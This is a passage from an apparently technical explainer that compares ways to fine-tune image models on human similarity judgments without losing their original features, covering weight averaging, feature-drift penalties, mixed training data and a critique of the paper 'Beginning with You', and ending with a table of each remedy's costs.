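Freezing part of the network does not always preserve its general features. In *Beginning with You*, fine-tuning changed only the attention layers' query, key and value matrices in the comparison model that lost its ability to match images with captions. All other weights were frozen. In a base-size transformer, these matrices contain about 21 million weights, roughly a quarter of the total.

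Freezing the whole backbone and training a small network on its output leaves the original features intact for other tasks. LoRA also preserves them, since users can switch off the correction it adds. They could use the tuned features to find clothes and the original ones to identify flowers. If they don't know the task in advance, they can concatenate the two feature vectors and train a linear classifier that can learn near-zero weights for the less useful half. This requires running the network twice, and a classifier with twice as many inputs needs more data to train well.

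### Averaging the old and new weights

Another option is to train as usual and then go part of the way back. If θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights and θ₁ the set after fine-tuning, the averaged model uses

θ = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

where a is between 0 and 1. With LoRA, this just means multiplying the correction by a, so users can try many values without any further training.

In the earlier two-feature example, fine-tuning doubled the weight on layout and cut the weight on species to 0.1, and retrieval then returned the wrong flower. With a = 0.5, the weights are 1.5 for layout and 0.55 for species. The photograph of the right species is now at distance 0.45 and the wrong one at 0.55, so retrieval returns the right flower. The layout difference of 0.04 also grows to 0.06, which exceeds the 0.05 margin in the hinge loss. Any a between 0.25 and about 0.58 both meets the margin and retrieves the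 right flower.

Real networks are less predictable because their features don't change in proportion to their weights. A model halfway between two good ones can be worse than either. As with the choice of checkpoint, researchers will overstate the gains if they pick the value of a using the test tasks.

### Penalising changes in the features

A penalty on weights treats equal changes equally, though one may affect every image and another almost none. A feature-drift penalty measures the effect on images directly. One version compares the old and new features of each image in a reference set:

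drift = average of 1 − cos(f(x), f₀(x))

where f₀ is the original backbone and f is the current one. Another compares the old and new similarities between pairs of reference images, which leaves the features free to rotate together. If every vector turned by 90 degrees in the same way, the pairwise penalty would be zero and the per-image penalty would be 1. The pairwise version is enough for nearest-neighbour search, but a CLIP model that still has to match captions needs the per-image version.

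The best perceptual evidence for this approach comes from gLocal, whose neighbourhood term works similarly. Adding that term preserved only slightly more nearest neighbours than penalising the map alone. Muttenthaler and colleagues later found that the teacher's map, which lacks the term, did about as well as gLocal on other tasks. Soft targets may have made the term unnecessary.

A penalty of this kind can still leave substantial losses, as it did when Chong and colleagues tuned models of brain activity towards DreamSim. The reference images also need to resemble those the model will later be used on. A penalty measured only on NIGHTS images might do little to preserve the features needed for flowers or satellite photographs. The penalty can't be too strong either, since retrieval and counting improve only if some distances change.

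### Mixing in other training data

Researchers can also keep training on the original task alongside the judgments:

loss = (1 − m)L_judgments + mL_original

If m is 0.2, the original task has a fifth of the weight in the combined loss. For DINO, L_original would be its usual loss on different crops of an image. For CLIP, it would be the loss for matching images with captions, which would directly penalise the collapse in *Beginning with You*. If m is close to 1, ordinary pretraining is the main task and the human judgments have only a small influence.

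An option that needs fewer resources is to mix NIGHTS with triplets made from ImageNet categories. Sundaram and colleagues trained on each set separately and found that ImageNet triplets often preserved classification better, while NIGHTS helped more with retrieval and counting. The AligNet results also support using comparisons between related and unrelated images. But mixing the sets might reduce the gains from each instead of combining them, so the mixture needs to be tested separately.

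When training mixes NIGHTS with other data, each step includes fewer NIGHTS triplets. If half of each batch of 16 comes from NIGHTS, one pass through its 13,900 triplets takes about 1,738 steps, twice as many as without mixing. Retrieval could then decline later just because the model is trained on the human judgments more slowly. Comparing runs after the same number of NIGHTS triplets would rule this out.

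### Training on human judgments first

*Beginning with You* reverses the usual order by training on NIGHTS before image-text pretraining. The resulting model beat one that started from random weights on 23 of 29 classification benchmarks, tied on one, and lost on five. It also matched or beat that model at retrieving both captions and images on the two retrieval benchmarks, COCO and Flickr30k.

The changes in accuracy varied widely. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 73.2%, while on Caltech101 it fell from 47.9% to 44.7%. Accuracy at counting objects in Clevr images rose from 11.5% to 16.1%, but random guessing among the eight possible answers would give 12.5%, so neither model could count well.

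Hu, Zhao and their co-authors conclude that human judgments work best at the start of training, because the comparison model they tuned after pretraining collapsed. But they fine-tuned that model for a fixed length, with no penalty for moving away from the original features, so a shorter or more restricted run might have preserved the link with text.

It's also unclear how much the human judgments contributed. The random-weight model had no first stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human answers from the effect of training on any triplets. Running the first stage on the same images with shuffled labels would help. The team also notes that the random seed can change ImageNet accuracy by several percentage points, about as much as their 3.8-point gain, but they don't mention repeating either run with another seed. All 29 benchmark scores come from the same two models, so winning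 on 23 of them doesn't remove this problem.

The paper is inconsistent about when the advantage appeared. According to the abstract, gains on ImageNet emerged after about 15 of the 32 epochs, but the results section describes a sizeable head start that lasted throughout training. If the gains come late, starting with NIGHTS doesn't save much training time.

### What the remedies cost

The table lists the main drawback of each remedy and how much the remedy reduces agreement with people. The NIGHTS figures are differences from the LoRA results that Fu and colleagues reported.

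| Remedy | Main cost | Agreement with people given up |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Repeated transfer tests, with separate data for the final report | Part of the gain, which was 4.5 points for DINO on NIGHTS |
| Frozen backbone with an MLP head | A small extra network | 3.4 points for DINO and 6.6 for CLIP on NIGHTS |
| Frozen backbone with a linear map | Fitting the map | On THINGS, 1.0 point for SigLIP and 15.0 for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B, compared with AligNet |
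| AligNet | A strong teacher and millions of machine-labelled triplets | None on THINGS, compared with direct fine-tuning |
| Averaged weights | Tests at several values of a | More as a gets smaller |
| Feature-drift penalty | Running the original model on reference images | More as the penalty gets stronger |
| Mixed training data | More computation per human judgment, and access to suitable data | More as the share of other data grows |
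| NIGHTS before captions | A new pretraining run | Not reported after the captions |

The last remedy takes by far the most compute for anyone who already has a trained backbone. In *Beginning with You*, training on the captions took about 3,800 GPU-hours. That stage could also undo much of the model's agreement with human judgments, and the paper doesn't report NIGHTS accuracy afterward.
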